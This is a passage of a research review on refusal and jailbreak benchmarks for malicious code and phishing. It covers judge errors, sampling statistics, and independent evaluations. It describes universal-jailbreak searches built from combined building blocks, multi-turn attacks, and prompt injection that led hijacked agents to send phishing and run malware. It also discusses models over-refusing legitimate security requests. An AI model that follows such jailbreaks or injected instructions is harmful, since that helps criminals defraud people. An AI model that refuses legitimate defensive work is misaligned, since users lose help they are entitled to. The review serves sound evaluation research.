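ChatGPT-4's labelling errors make RMCBench's rate of harmful answers less trustworthy than its refusal rate. ChatGPT-4 found 65 refusals where the researchers found 60, so the refusal rate is nearly right. But it labelled 195 answers harmful (72% of the sample), while the researchers found 171 (64%), mainly because it counted unreadable fragments of malicious code as harmful.

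Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that Meta's judges undercounted the answers that would help an attacker. Of the answers the judges labeled helpful, 94% were (the precision), but the judges identified only 84% of all the helpful answers (the recall). If those figures hold for the whole test, the true compliance rate was about 0.52 × 0.94 / 0.84, or 58%, rather than 52%.

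For MalwareBench, three experts labelled 300 answers. Li and colleagues treated the majority label as correct and compared three judge models against it. Each judge had to decide whether an answer was a refusal and, if not, rate it from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (detailed instructions with well-developed code).

| Judge model | Same decision on refusal | Same rating, with 1–2 and 3–4 grouped | Exactly the same rating | Average refusal rate it reported |
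|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.67% | 80.33% | 67.67% | 45.05% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.00% | 67.33% | 53.00% | 63.20% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.00% | 69.33% | 40.33% | 40.68% |

The last column covers the jailbreak test. All three judges scored the same answers from 29 models, yet the average refusal rate ranged from 41% to 63% depending on the judge. This 22-point spread is larger than the jailbreak effect reported in the abstract.

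GPT-4o-mini was the outlier because it misclassified many answers as refusals. In the hand-labelled sample, it did this for about 25% of the answers and made the opposite error for about 1%, so it overstated the refusal rate by roughly 23 points. GPT-4o overstated it by about 4 points, and Llama 3.3 understated it by 7. If the 300 answers were typical, correcting for these errors gives refusal rates of 41%, 40% and 48%. These are much closer together, and on the whole closer to the abstract's 39.92% than to the 49.65% in the tables. The jailbreaks may therefore have had an effect larger than 8 points, though the scores for plain requests would need the same correction.

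RMCBench, CyberSecEval and MalwareBench all report how well their judges agree with people. Young and Moody write that none of the thirteen sets does, although their own entry on MalwareBench describes its check. According to the review, none of the sets measures how well independent labellers agree with each other about refusals.

The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

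$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Suppose two people each call 90% of the answers refusals. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A low κ would suggest that the definition of a refusal was too vague to apply consistently. A vague definition matters more for models with safe-completion training, because their partial answers are harder to classify.

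### Why the rates can't be compared

The test sets differ too much for their published figures to show that one group of models is safer than another, or that safeguards have improved over time. The table adds three more sets from the Young and Moody review: CySecBench, which uses requests written by language models; CIRCLE, which tests chatbots that can run code themselves; and Innoc2Scam-bench, which contains ordinary programming requests.

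| Set | Requests | What the user asks for | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (2023) | 1,000 | Help with techniques from a catalogue of attacks | 52–53% complied with |
| RMCBench (2024) | 473 | New malicious code, or work on existing malicious code | 28.71% refused |
| CySecBench (2025) | 12,662 | Help with ten types of attack | Jailbreak succeeded on 17.4% (Claude) to 88.4% (Gemini) |
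| MalwareBench (2025) | 3,520 | Malicious code, with jailbreaks | 39.92% refused, according to the abstract |
| CIRCLE (2025) | 1,260 | Code that uses up the processor, memory or disk | 0.5% (GPT-4.1) and 7.1% (o4-mini) refused |
| Innoc2Scam-bench (2025) | 1,559 | Ordinary programming help | 12.7–43.8% of replies contained malicious code |

Innoc2Scam-bench consists of innocent programming requests, so a model should not refuse them. It tests whether the model puts a link to a scam website into the code. The benchmark includes only requests that led all four of the initial models to produce malicious code, which makes it harder than a random sample of programming questions. A 40% result on Innoc2Scam-bench is hardly comparable to a 40% result on MalwareBench. RedCode and JAWS-Bench, covered later, also differ because they test models that act as programming agents.

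Even within one set, a refusal rate can mix requests for harmful code, such as "write a keylogger" (a program that records everything typed on a computer), with requests for information, such as "explain how a keylogger works", which any security course would teach. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished study, in which thirteen models built for programming refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied much more often with requests for harmful code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. If that result holds up, testers could raise a model's refusal rate by adding more requests for explanations.

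In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) separated requests for code from requests for knowledge. They collected 3,133 requests from RMCBench, MalwareBench, CySecBench and AdvBench, an older set of general harmful requests. Five models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, classified each request by majority vote. After a final quality check, the bank contained 1,554 requests for code, with a separate group of 388 requests for knowledge.

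The five models agreed closely, with a κ of 0.876 (95% confidence interval 0.862 to 0.888). However, Young and Moody also report that the models were unanimous on 69.3% of the requests, which would limit κ to about 0.75 if all five had labelled every request. Both figures can be right because, as Young and Moody explain in their review, κ covers only the requests on which every model returned a valid label. In that case, κ must exclude a good many requests.

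The κ also measures agreement about the requests, not about what counts as a refusal. No person checked the five models' labels for that statistic, so the models could agree and all make the same mistake. All 388 knowledge requests come from AdvBench, which researchers have used since 2023, and models refuse its plain requests almost every time. If testers compare those 388 with code requests from newer sets, some of the gap in refusal rates could come from the difference in source. Comparing them with the 129 code requests in AdvBench would be fairer.

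The same problem makes it hard to measure progress. The models in RMCBench and MalwareBench are from early 2025 at the latest, and most are much older than today's chatbots. ChatGPT-4 scored 35.73% on RMCBench and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, but an unknown part of that difference comes from the requests and the scoring. A fair comparison would give both models the same requests and use the same judge to score their answers.

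### Small samples and repeated attempts

Many tests are much smaller than these, including a US government comparison with 30 requests that a later section covers. Suppose a model complies with 2 of 30 harmful requests, a rate of 6.7%. The textbook formula from the first section gives an impossible range, from −2% to 16%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, avoids this:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

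If a model complies with 2 of 30 requests, its compliance rate is 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 21%. A second model that complied with 6 of the 30 would have a rate of 20% and an interval from about 10% to 37%. It complied three times as often, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. With 320 requests, as in MalwareBench, the same rate of 6.7% would have an interval from about 4% to 10%.

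These calculations treat each request as an independent trial, but requests in large benchmarks often aren't independent. MalwareBench's 3,520 jailbreak requests are eleven versions each of 320 originals, and Meta's 1,000 were made by combining the same fragments. A model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others, so the results are more uncertain than they would be with the same number of independent requests.

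A low compliance rate can also understate how much a user can get by trying repeatedly. In the first section's example, a 5% chance per try became about 64% over 20 independent tries. The size of this effect depends on how the 5% is spread across the requests. Two models could each comply 5% of the time on a benchmark of 100 requests, one because it has a 5% chance of complying with any of them, the other because it always complies with the same five and never with the rest. After 20 tries at each request, an attacker would get answers to about 64 of the 100 from the first model and still only five from the second.

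A benchmark that asks each question once, like RMCBench, can't distinguish these two models. Collecting three answers per request, as CyberSecEval does, helps a little if the testers report how often the answers to one request differ. Meta's overall score combines all the answers, which hides those differences. The second model's weakness is also easier to fix, because its developer can find the five requests and train the model to refuse them.

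### Whether to publish the requests

Most of these sets of requests are free to download, so other researchers can test new models on the same requests and check earlier results for mistakes. But criminals can also use the requests, and the requests can end up in the data that developers use to train new models.

Publishing plain requests gives criminals little help, since nobody needs a benchmark to think of asking for ransomware. Jailbreaks are more useful to them. Chen and colleagues used all 78 templates available on a website that had closed by June 2024, and they published the combined requests online. The MalwareBench set is on GitHub. Published jailbreaks become less effective as developers train models against them, which may be why RMCBench's templates worked so badly on ChatGPT-4. They can still work on an open-weight model that nobody updates.

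A developer that trains on a benchmark's published requests, deliberately or by collecting text from the web, may produce a model that refuses those requests but still answers similar ones. Its score would rise with little gain in safety. Bhatt and colleagues warn of training-data contamination in the parts of CyberSecEval that come from public code. They list the source of each item so that developers can leave it out of training, but this only works if developers cooperate.

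Gating is a compromise in which researchers have to apply for access to the data. Young and Moody state several times, as one of their main findings, that none of the thirteen sets is gated, but their own entry on MOCHA, a set that spreads a malicious task over several messages, contradicts this. It describes the test requests as a gated download and says that the training requests are available only from MOCHA's authors. The review also reports that none of the sets has a policy for removing dangerous material and that five don't state a licence where readers would first look for it.

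Young and Moody restrict access to their own bank of 1,554 requests and recommend the same for other sets with many malware requests. Their bank gains little from this, because every request in it came from a set that was already public. Restricting access makes it slightly harder to find the most dangerous requests in one place, but it can't undo the earlier releases or keep those requests out of training data. To keep requests out of training data, testers need new ones that they never publish, but outsiders then have to take the scores on trust, as they do with OpenAI's internal jailbreak tests.

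## Refusal tests for phishing messages

Phishing messages are harder to police than malicious code because a bank's real fraud alert and a criminal's copy of it can have identical wording. They differ in who sends them, where the link leads and what the sender will do with the information. A chatbot asked to write the message has no access to these facts, and the user can add the link afterwards.

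A refusal test for phishing mostly measures how a chatbot responds to a request's stated or implied purpose. Suppose a user asks for a short, polite email telling a bank's customers to sign in and check a payment. If the user adds that the plan is to rob the customers, the chatbot should refuse. If the user says they work in the bank's communications department, it should help. Most requests don't state a purpose like these, so the chatbot has to guess the purpose.

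Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review), compared the persuasion techniques in phishing and genuine messages. They scored each message on pairs of techniques such as authority and scarcity. Among messages written by people, every pair they report scored higher in phishing than in genuine messages. Among messages written by language models, only two of the 21 pairs scored clearly higher in phishing, both by small margins, and twelve scored higher in genuine messages. Language models seem to make genuine messages pushier too. The messages came from different collections, which may explain part of the change.

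Some messages are recognisable as phishing from their text. Almost nobody outside a tax office has an honest reason to demand payment in its name, and a text message asking for a one-time passcode is suspicious whoever sends it. Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, relied on signs like these when they had models sort requests into phishing and legitimate ones. A rule against impersonating well-known organisations could catch many phishing messages, but it would also block a security trainer who needs a fake Microsoft alert, and it would miss an appeal for an invented charity like the one Reuters got from Grok.

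### Legitimate requests that look like phishing

Some people have legitimate reasons to ask a chatbot for a phishing email. Companies send simulated ones to their own staff, engineers who test spam filters and researchers like Heiding need realistic examples, and a novelist may want one for a plot. Reuters' reporters used research and fiction as cover stories, and a chatbot has little means of verifying such claims. A developer that blocks all these requests loses honest users, but if its model accepts every stated purpose, anyone can get past the safeguard by lying.

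Models can mistake defensive questions for phishing requests. Mishra and colleagues had five open-weight models label 70,015 requests. Llama 3.1 labelled 26% of the legitimate ones as phishing and Phi-3 labelled 21%, while the other three models labelled 5% to 6%. Many of the errors involved defensive questions, such as how to recognise a web address that imitates Amazon's. The models were instructed to label uncertain cases as phishing, which probably added to the false alarms.

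A refusal test for phishing would be more informative if testers sent the same request several times, changing only the stated purpose, and included requests from real trainers and researchers.

### What the developers forbid

Whether a request is allowed under the main developers' usage policies also depends mostly on its purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to "generate content for fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, extortion, phishing" and related abuses. It exempts authorised security testing in its section on breaking into computer systems, and clearly disclosed fiction in its section on disinformation. The section on fraud contains neither exemption, so it isn't clear whether a company may use Claude to write a phishing drill for its own staff.

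OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't use the word phishing. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* mentions phishing explicitly in its rules for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) leaves more room. It bans content that facilitates "Spam, phishing, or malware" but lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Those could cover the trainer, the researcher and the novelist, although Google doesn't promise an exception to any of them. Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* governs posts on its platforms rather than requests to its chatbot. It bans attempts to defraud people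 and allows posts that educate others about scams.

xAI's policy now calls the company SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids phishing and jailbreaking, and lets people get round its safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have written consent. Anthropic also requires authorisation for jailbreaking, and OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" altogether. A reporter who tests ChatGPT without asking first would therefore break OpenAI's rules, even with requests in plain English.

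Anthropic's guidance on agents (models that carry out tasks such as building a website) forbids using them to create "websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages", whatever the purpose. A tester can check compliance with that rule by looking at the page, but can't check an email that names no one in the same way.

### From PhishBots to GuardPhish

*From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (Roy and colleagues, 2024) was an early academic test of commercial chatbots, covering ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. According to Mishra and colleagues, it showed that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could produce working phishing emails and imitation websites without a jailbreak. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that the models could also write new malicious requests, which Roy's team fed back to them to get more phishing material. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the study is mainly of historical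 interest.

GuardPhish, from April 2026, is much larger and covers four channels: web pages, emails, text messages and phone call scripts. Mishra and colleagues drew about 42 scenarios from reports of real campaigns. GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing requests for the first three channels, and Grok wrote the phishing requests for phone calls and all the legitimate requests. The researchers then removed notes such as "for educational purposes only", because these changed what a request appeared to be for. That makes sense, but it means the test provides little evidence about how models respond to the excuses Reuters used.

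To measure refusals, Mishra and colleagues sampled 800 requests, 200 per channel, and sent them to eight open-weight models running offline. The response rate is the share of requests that got any substantive answer. The attack success rate counts only output that a criminal could use directly. The paper defines it as a share of the answers, but the reported figures only make sense as shares of all the requests. Llama 3.1, for example, answered 10 of the 200 web requests and has a success rate of 2.5%, which would be a quarter of one web page if it were a share of the answers.

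| Model | Any answer, all channels | Usable web page | Usable email | Usable text message | Usable call script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 84% | 97.5% | 98% | 98.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 94% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 75% | 68.5% | 85.5% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55% | 53% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 54% | 13% | 26.5% | 37% | 36% |
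| Gemma 2 27B | 53% | 35% | 45.5% | 48% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 2.5% | 4% | 33.5% | 19.5% |

The first column of figures averages the four channels. With 200 requests per channel, each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, far too small to explain the gap between Vicuna and Llama 3.1. The paper doesn't explain who judged whether outputs were usable, so the success rates are less certain than that margin suggests.

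Models sometimes answered requests without producing anything usable, mostly when asked for web pages. On average, the eight models answered 67% of web page requests but produced a usable page for only 50%. For text messages, the figures were 59% and 57%. A small model may produce a fake login page that doesn't work, as DeepSeek-R1 apparently often did, but when a model writes a text message, it is nearly always good enough to send. Refusal therefore matters more for messages than for code, where a model's lack of skill sometimes protects people.

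In Mishra and colleagues' figures, web pages had the lowest average success rate, which contradicts their conclusion that text messages consistently had the lowest rates. Text messages were the lowest or joint lowest channel for four models but the highest for two.

Llama 3.1 was the hardest to misuse, but Mishra and colleagues suspect that it was just cautious in general rather than good at spotting phishing, which would fit its 26% false-alarm rate when labelling. They could have checked by also asking the models to fulfil some of the legitimate requests, but they report results only for the phishing ones.

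The eight models are also a poor guide to today's consumer chatbots. Six of them date from 2023 or 2024, all are small by current standards, and none had the layers of protection that ChatGPT or Claude has. The results are more relevant to a company that runs such a model on its own computers and assumes its built-in refusals are enough.

### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

Five of the eight models had also labelled the full set of requests, and each missed between 0.8% and 4% of those finally labelled as phishing. Phi-3 missed 0.8%, yet it produced usable phishing material for 86% of the requests in the refusal test. If the 800 requests in that test were typical of the full set, Phi-3 wrote the material for at least 85% of them despite being able to recognise them as phishing. The same calculation gives about 50% for Gemma 2. Mishra and colleagues call this an enforcement gap.

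The labelling scores are somewhat inflated, because the final labels came mostly from the five models' own majority vote. The models also had a page of instructions describing what phishing looks like when they labelled messages, but only the request when they wrote them. The request alone didn't prompt them to use what they knew about phishing, much as a person who would spot a scam during a fraud-awareness course might type up the same letter without thinking when a colleague asks for it.

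That suggests checking each request before the model answers it. Mishra and colleagues trained five small classifiers to do this, and the best labelled 98.27% of unseen requests correctly. It may do worse on requests from real users. Grok wrote all the legitimate requests and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the phishing ones, so the classifier could have partly learned to tell the two chatbots' styles apart.

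Half of the GuardPhish requests are phishing, but a real chatbot would receive a much smaller share. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is phishing and the classifier mislabels 1.73% of both phishing and legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block about 983 of the 1,000 phishing requests and about 17,300 legitimate ones, so around 95% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. A developer could use such a classifier to choose which requests to check more closely, but refusing everything it flags would be a bad idea.

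### What developers report about fraud

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to help commit fraud in agentic settings, where the model takes actions as well as writing text. The comparison doesn't show how often either model helps, and it covers a different task from writing a single email in a chat window.

Anthropic's headline results combine tests from across its usage policy with tests of user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that it rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

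An overall score like this can hide a large change in one area. If fraud were one of twenty equally weighted subjects, a model whose safe-answer rate on fraud fell from 100% to 60% would lose only 2 points overall. A buyer worried about phishing needs a separate score for fraud, the number of fraud requests tested, and a few examples of them. Without the examples, the buyer can't tell whether the requests openly described a scam, which makes them easy to refuse, or disguised it with a plausible excuse.

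### What researchers study and what they neglect

Chen, Wu and colleagues searched 10,400 records and selected 56 studies of phishing written by language models, including some from 2026. By their classification, 35 of the studies generate phishing material, 16 analyse the text or people's reactions to it, and 18 propose defences. (Some do more than one of these.)

Ways of getting phishing material out of a model can be grouped by what the attacker controls. Attackers can ask outright, give the model a role, supply a setting or facts about the victim, or split the job into harmless-looking parts. They can also rewrite the output, automate the whole process or retrain the model. Refusal tests are best suited to direct requests, where the purpose is visible. When an attacker supplies a few facts about a person and asks for a friendly email, the request may give the model no reason to refuse.

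The review's main criticism is that researchers often check whether a message looks like plausible phishing and less often whether anyone clicks, reveals a password or pays. Many user studies have a similar weakness because they test whether people can tell that AI wrote a message. Someone can correctly guess that a chatbot wrote an email and still believe it came from their bank, since the bank may well use a chatbot to write its emails.

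Only three of the 18 defences examine the request to the model; the other 15 examine the finished text. Genuine and fraudulent messages can look very similar, so the request and the conversation around it may contain evidence that the finished email doesn't. But only the chatbot's operator can use this evidence, because the recipient's email provider doesn't see the conversation.

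## Independent comparisons of models under attack

People who are refused phishing material or malware can disguise the request, keep asking or try another chatbot. Several organisations outside the AI companies have therefore compared models under attack. They send every model the same harmful requests, apply the same jailbreaks and record how often each model complies.

Test results apply to real users only if each model is tested with its public safeguards on. For a closed model, those include the developer's filters, which a downloaded open-weight model lacks. Testers who try many jailbreaks should also report the result for the most effective one, because an average understates the risk, as it did for MalwareBench.

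### Two US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

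Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 86 points, but the figures cover only one jailbreaking technique. If the American developers had already trained their models against it and DeepSeek hadn't, a different jailbreak might have produced a much smaller gap. The announcement also had a political purpose. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

To address the problem of relying on one jailbreak, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reported the most effective one. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with planning attacks, developing malicious code, committing sabotage and evading security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cybersecurity tasks are legitimate without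 one.

GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, even with the best jailbreak. CAISI also counted the relevant details in each answer, since an answer can comply with a request and still be useless. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program). Each task gives the model a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model works as an agent, using tools over as many as 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten tasks.

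A user who announces a plan to sabotage a former employer's network gives the model an obvious reason to refuse. The ExploitBench tasks state no malicious purpose, and security researchers do this kind of work every day, but a criminal could use the finished exploit just as well. A refusal rate for openly malicious requests therefore mostly measures protection against people who admit what they are doing. In RMCBench, models likewise refused far less often when a request lacked a giveaway term.

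The ExploitBench tasks also differed in length and content, so the contrast can't be attributed to wording alone. To isolate the effect of the stated purpose, CAISI would have to give the model the same task with and without it. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. A model that doesn't refuse a task may still fail to complete it. On the full benchmark of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters off.

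### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard from July 2026 reports how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To get these figures, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the developers' APIs.

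The requests covered five domains, with 72 requests for each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. Half were plainly harmful. The other half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose. This mixture avoids the main weakness of CAISI's 30 requests.

Sending every request with every combination would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than four succeeded. The remaining combinations had to succeed on at least half of another 24 requests, and then on at least 54 of the full 72 to count as universal.

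The headline cost is an average over the random combinations:

$$\text{cost to jailbreak} = \frac{\text{total spent on the search}}{\text{number of universal jailbreaks found}}$$

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost | Estimated cost of finding just one, for cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 |
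| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5's average in the cyber domain alone was $24. The overall average is higher partly because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts only once toward it.

Expertise made a big difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the random and expert results to report 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Many share building blocks, so there are probably far fewer separate weaknesses.

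The last column of the table addresses this problem by assuming that the attacker wants only one universal jailbreak and by adjusting for combinations that are nearly the same. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The larger test is expensive but necessary, because a jailbreak that works on half of all requests will succeed on at least six out of eight about 14% of the time. If the attacker gives every candidate the larger test from the start, the estimates rise to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the models stay in the same order.

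All of these figures are API prices for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude the work of collecting 67 building blocks and writing software to combine them, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

The $14,200 should be read differently because it reflects the size of the search. It is the same wherever the testers found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. Breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could cost slightly more than that or enormously more. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million.

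*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Errors by the judge model, which scored the answers automatically, may partly explain the discrepancy. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the judge had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would typically score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge missed only 11% in cyber and rarely counted a failed jailbreak as a success, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

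The testers used only attacks they had fixed in advance and left out methods that adjust to a model's answers. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The testers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones, and a narrow jailbreak may be all that a criminal needs for one phishing campaign. According to F5's *adversarial tales*, the US Commerce Department placed controls on an Anthropic model in June 2026. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, was no reason to recall the model. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days.

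None of FAR.AI's five domains includes phishing or fraud. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have worked hardest on defences against weapons and cyber attacks, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. If they are right, the weak results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that their safeguards against fraud are probably weak as well. Strong results don't show that a model is well defended against fraud, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have excellent defences against bioweapons and ordinary ones against fake charity appeals.

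### Single messages and conversations

Each of FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, but real users can read a refusal and respond to it. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single messages, and also ran about 7,000 attacks across 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt.

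| Model | Attack success, single message | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost identically against single-message attacks, but in conversations GPT-5.4 complied with harmful requests more than twice as often. A company choosing between them on the usual benchmarks would have missed this difference. Reuters had already found the same weakness in GPT-5 by politely asking a second time.

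Turning on reasoning, the only difference between the two settings of Grok 4.1 Fast, halved the attack success rate in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no mention of such effects in the public benchmarks or model cards they reviewed. A test report that gives only the name "Grok 4.1 Fast" therefore omits a setting that can substantially change the result.

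The result for Nova 2 Lite is odd. An attacker who has a whole conversation can begin with the best single message, so with the same requests and equal skill, attacks should succeed at least as often in conversations as in single messages. Yet all three Amazon models resisted attacks much better in conversations, probably because Cisco's two sets of attacks differed in content or difficulty. If so, GPT-5.4's rise from 3% to 25% reflects both persistence and a change of test. Comparing different models within one column is more reliable than comparing one model's results across columns.

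Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and chose many of the prompts for their high success rate. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often ChatGPT or Gemini fails in ordinary use. The tests also covered much more than crime, and profanity was among the models' weakest areas in single-message tests. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if companies conclude that built-in safeguards are not enough.

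Academic researchers also found large drops in safety scores under attack. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on standard safety benchmarks and then on published jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 ranked first on both tests, but fell from 92% safe to 54%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88% to 41%. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the benchmarks, with 67%, but second under attack, with 46%, even though the report describes it as last or nearly last on every measure.

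### The UK's AI Security Institute and newer models

Britain's AI Security Institute attacks models before and after release, often in cooperation with their developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of its researchers, says the institute's team found universal jailbreaks for every leading system it tested. The effort required varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to deliberate engineering.

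The institute's perfect record is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break two models, because FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks, while people who spend hours on one model can learn from each refusal. The talk also dates from around the time of GPT-5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since improved their layered defences.

Davies also reports that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This supports the suspicion that strong results in weapons tests don't carry over to fraud.

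Newer models have appeared since July, and the ranking may have changed. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, with a score of 93 against 98 for the leader. F5 uses its own tests, so Grok's ranking could reflect improved safeguards or only different tests.

The security company Gray Swan has launched another comparison of newer models, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

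These figures measure prompt injection, in which an attacker targets a user by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for that user. In CAISI's 2025 test of a similar weakness, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated office. A model that ignores a stranger's hidden instructions may still write a scam when its own user asks for one, so Gemini 4 Argon's good score doesn't show that Google has fixed the problems FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

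Scale AI's *Fortress* is more relevant to phishing. Its roughly 1,010 adversarial requests, written by experts, include a category for criminal and financial activities. Each request has a harmless counterpart to measure over-refusal, which FAR.AI's ranking doesn't take into account.

### Why the weakest model matters

A criminal whom one chatbot refuses can try another. FAR.AI concludes that the safety of the public depends largely on the weakest capable model within reach. If moving between models costs nothing, the cost of misuse is

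$$C = \min_{i \in G} C_i$$

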